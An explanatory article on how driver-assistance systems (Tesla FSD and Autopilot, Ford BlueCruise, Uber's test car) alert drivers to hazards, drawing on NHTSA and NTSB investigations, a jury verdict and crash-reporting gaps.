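The total time a car takes to alert its driver to a hazard does not show whether to speed up recognition of the hazard or the alert that follows. Suppose a Tesla is travelling at 110 km/h when a dust cloud comes into view, 12 seconds before the car would hit a stationary lorry inside it. The system recognises the dust after 9 seconds and alerts the driver 1.5 seconds later. That leaves the driver 1.5 seconds, or 46 metres, which is less than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds in simulators. If the alert came as soon as the system recognised the dust, the driver would have 3 seconds, still too few for many people. If the system instead recognised the dust after 4 seconds and still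 took 1.5 seconds to alert the driver, the driver would have 6.5 seconds.

The system stays on for ten seconds after an alert, but here the car would hit the lorry long before that time was up, so the fourth interval on its own can overstate how long the driver has to respond. The fifth is closer to the time actually available, though a driver who got an alert 40 seconds before a crash may have thought the problem was over.

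NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise, what confidence threshold triggers each alert, and how many hits, misses and false alarms the detection software produced in tests. With those figures, the agency could judge whether Tesla set the thresholds sensibly or the detector was too poor for any threshold to work well.

Another request concerns a change in 2024, when Tesla turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have done this because drivers learn to ignore alarms that are often unnecessary. But a driver can easily miss a silent yellow message, as some drivers reading magazines in the 2014 simulator experiment missed a silent symbol.

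The letter also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each overstates what the system can do. Overstated claims could well make drivers less watchful, although raising drivers' expectations did not slow their emergency responses in the experiment by Russell and colleagues.

Tesla had until 12 August to answer. Neither its answer nor any outcome seems to have been published by early December 2026. In a separate investigation of FSD, which began in October 2025 after reports of cars running red lights, Tesla twice delayed its answers, according to The Next Web.

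### How a missing warning can be a defect at Level 2

At Level 2 the driver must notice every system limit, with or without a warning. Yet NHTSA is investigating whether a car is defective because it did not help the driver do this. It defines the alleged defect as a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

A driver can be at fault for looking away while the maker is also at fault for a design that made looking away more dangerous than it had to be. The driver has a duty to act on the road, but a product can still be defective if it carries an unreasonable risk when ordinary people use it. NHTSA had already told manufacturers in 2016 guidance that a system might be unreasonably dangerous if it did not allow for foreseeable situations in which an inattentive driver has to take back control.

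The argument that the car should recognise when a situation is too difficult is particularly strong for degraded cameras. The driver cannot see the camera's picture, so only the car can detect that glare has washed it out.

Tesla's cars already have camera degradation alerts, and drivers who are used to them will tend to take silence as a sign that the cameras are fine. Requiring warnings at Level 2 could make drivers less vigilant, but the existing alerts already pose that risk.

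### Tesla's side of the visibility case

NHTSA has not found a defect, and Tesla has some reasonable points. Tesla states on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous, although the statement is in a footnote to the words "Drives for You". Nine crashes are also few for a system that has run in more than three million cars, though nobody outside Tesla knows how often FSD drives in glare or fog.

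In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Musk defended the decision to use cameras alone, arguing that this would be safer because ordinary radar added more noise than useful information. A radar that reports a bridge as an obstacle can make a car brake unnecessarily. But Musk also accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, and said that no such radar existed. Electrek says such radars are now common.

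NHTSA has an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras. Electrek expects the document to show that radar catches hazards cameras miss. This may be right, but the contents are not public, and the title is not evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

Tesla also said in April 2025 that "direct photon counting", a new way of processing the camera signal, eliminates the effect of glare. If so, it would be a better remedy than any warning, because the driver would not have to do anything. It would help less with fog and dust, which block or scatter the light before it reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked for the test results.

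A more cautious system would also have drawbacks, because unnecessary braking annoys owners and can surprise the driver behind. On the day NHTSA sent its letter on visibility, it closed a four-year-old investigation into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Tesla could take this as a sign that it has some room to make its cars react more readily to unclear camera images. In the letter, NHTSA asked what Tesla had changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether the system missed more real problems as a result.

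### The Autopilot investigation and the 2023 recall

NHTSA's earlier investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler Level 2 system, began in August 2021 after Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, the agency had found 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 59 of the crashes that it examined in detail, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds beforehand, and in 19 of those for ten seconds or more. Most drivers braked or steered very late or not at all.

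Five seconds is long enough for most people to take over if they are looking at the road. But some drivers on the Swedish test track watched an obstacle for that long and still waited for the car to act. Crash records usually don't show whether a driver was looking away or watching and waiting, and the two problems need different remedies.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot was too permissive and did not do enough to check whether drivers were paying attention. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all of those it had sold with Autopilot in the United States. It disagreed with the agency's analysis but sent out a software update that made alerts more prominent and suspended drivers' use of the system if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. Crashes continued in updated cars, and in April 2024 NHTSA began examining whether the recall was adequate.

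The recall treated weak driver monitoring as a safety problem, even though the drivers all had a duty to watch the road. The visibility investigation raises a further problem, because better monitoring would bring the driver's eyes back to the road but would not warn the driver that the cameras had stopped working properly.

### How a jury divided the blame

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami had to assign percentages of fault for an Autopilot crash. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

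In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs claimed at trial that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn of its dangers. Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was solely to blame, partly because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. McGee accepted responsibility but testified that he had expected the car to help if he made a mistake.

The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

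The percentages are one jury's view of one crash and don't set a rule for other courts. But the verdict shows that a jury can blame a driver who plainly broke his duty and still find the maker partly responsible. McGee also had much the same expectation as the test-track drivers who hit the rubbish bag, although he wasn't looking at the road.

### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes from early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary cars at night. The crashes killed three people. Neither the drivers nor the Mach-Es braked or steered before impact.

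In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford doing 120 km/h struck a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at that speed. The driver was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds, he looked at the road for no more than 0.4 seconds in total. Yet the driver monitoring system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

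The timer triggered an alert after the driver looked away for five seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road reset it. The driver had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash.

In Philadelphia, a driver who had been drinking was travelling at 117 km/h through roadworks with a 72 km/h limit. The driver-monitoring system recorded her eyes as on the road, with high confidence, throughout the last five seconds before the crash. A cabin camera image shows her holding a dark object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. The software could not distinguish between looking at the road and looking at an object in the same line of sight.

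The Philadelphia car also kept a record of what its camera and radar had detected:

| Time before impact | What the system registered |
|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 s | A moving vehicle 71 m ahead, off to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | No vehicle |
| 0.4 s | A stationary vehicle 15 m ahead, with a confidence of 0 out of 5 |
| Last 0.2 s | A request for a collision warning |

Automatic braking needed a confidence of 5. A camera picture taken one second before impact shows the stopped car, but the system was still registering no vehicle. Nobody knows whether the warning sounded before the crash, but it would have been useless.

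The system worked as Ford had designed it. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), the cruise control would not slow for a vehicle that the sensors had never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB that at long range the sensors can misidentify signs and bridges as stopped cars, and that braking suddenly for no reason endangers surrounding traffic. Automatic emergency braking had no such cut-off, but Ford did not expect its detection confidence to be high enough to trigger braking in conditions like these.

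Ford chose to accept missed detections to avoid false alarms, which may be reasonable if the driver is watching. But it also allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph (129 km/h), even though above 65 mph the cruise control would not slow for a stationary vehicle. Ford knew this limit exactly, so recognising it did not require a difficult estimate of the system's own confidence, yet the manual did not mention it.

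The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to the drivers, who were distracted and relied too much on the automation. It named the system's inability to detect the stopped car as a contributing factor in the San Antonio crash, and Ford's failure to limit the speed as one in the Philadelphia crash. It recommended that Ford's driver monitoring add up short glances away from the road and recognise a phone in the driver's line of sight.

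Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", as KTVZ reported. This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism of the system's design. NHTSA has a separate defect investigation of BlueCruise. The Philadelphia driver faces charges of homicide while driving under the influence, and the case had no trial date in March 2026, according to Newsday.

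### What Uber's test car registered in Tempe

The best-documented gap between what a system registered and what its operator learned comes from a March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. The car was a prototype that did all the driving, but its operator had to watch the road and step in when necessary, much as a Level 2 driver does.

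The NTSB found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 110 metres away. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It was not designed to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

Uber's software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to such an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms, so the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been watching a video on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

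Uber's system had much more useful information than it passed on to the operator. An object ahead whose label keeps changing is a sign of trouble, even if none of the labels is right. An alert triggered by the changing labels would have given the operator several seconds' warning, though it might also have sounded for many harmless bushes and road signs. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford had registered nothing in its path until the last half second, so passing on everything it had would not have helped. A designer can fix the first kind of failure by changing the alert, but the second needs better detection or a driver who is watching.

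### Teslas that stopped on the motorway

A car can also create danger by stopping. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two crashes from October 2025, both involving a 2020 Model 3. One had stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 4 in Florida at about 9.25 in the evening, and a lorry hit it. The other had stopped on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona, just after three in the morning, and a pickup truck hit it from behind. Both Tesla drivers died.

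Florida police said they did not know why a Tesla had stopped on a highway before a crash that killed its driver. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* used the place, model and time to match the crash to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA. In the report, Tesla lists the car's speed as zero and the driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". Tesla blacked out the account of what happened and the software version, so the public can't tell whether the system was Autopilot or FSD.

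The car may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, which would be a malfunction. Or the driver may have fallen ill, and the car may have stopped because nobody responded, as a Level 2 car approved under Regulation 171 must. In that case the system would have worked as intended, and the crash would show how dangerous it is to stop in a live lane. Electrek mentions both a false obstacle and a medical emergency, but acknowledges that it does not know whether the system caused the death.

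*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reports further cases from the same kind of records, again with redactions.

### Missing crashes and uncounted takeovers

American carmakers must report a crash if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, left a vehicle needing a tow, or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The driver may therefore have already taken over in a crash where the system is recorded as "engaged", and the record does not mean that the system caused the crash.

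A maker can report only the crashes it knows about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum that its staff monitor, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators called. Ford reported 35 Level 2 incidents between July 2021 and December 2025. The NTSB considers the national data incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that problems with its data and labels had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. The totals are also a poor way to compare companies, because a maker whose cars transmit more data may report more crashes even if its cars are no less safe.

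Investigators can still lack data after studying a crash for two years. The car in the San Antonio crash did not save what its forward sensors had detected, perhaps because it lost power, and no American rule required it to save this data. In the *Benavides* case, an expert for the plaintiffs recovered crash data that Tesla had said it could not find. The NTSB wants NHTSA to require cars to record when the system was available, when it was engaged and what alerts it gave, and to notify the manufacturer automatically after a crash.

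Redaction adds to the problem. Electrek reports that Tesla withholds the narrative in 99.9% of its reports as confidential business information. Yet after a Model 3 ran into a house in Texas in 2026 and killed a woman inside, a Tesla vice-president posted the car's speed and said the driver had overridden the system, according to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026). He may well be right, but a company that publishes such details when they clear its system and withholds them in other cases leaves outsiders with a one-sided sample.

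The most important number for judging drivers is how often they notice the glare and take over in time, and it is missing because those cases produce no crash and no report. If FSD failed to warn of impaired cameras in 10,000 dangerous situations and nine ended in a crash, drivers would have rescued the car 99.9% of the time. If there were only 20 such situations, the same nine crashes would mean that drivers rescued it 55% of the time.

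In its letter, NHTSA asks for the monthly mileage driven with FSD, with Autopilot and by hand. These figures would show the number of crashes per kilometre, but not how often drivers stepped in successfully. Carmakers could estimate that number from their own recordings, as researchers did with the takeovers in *BATON*, though they would have to separate takeovers that prevented a crash from routine ones.
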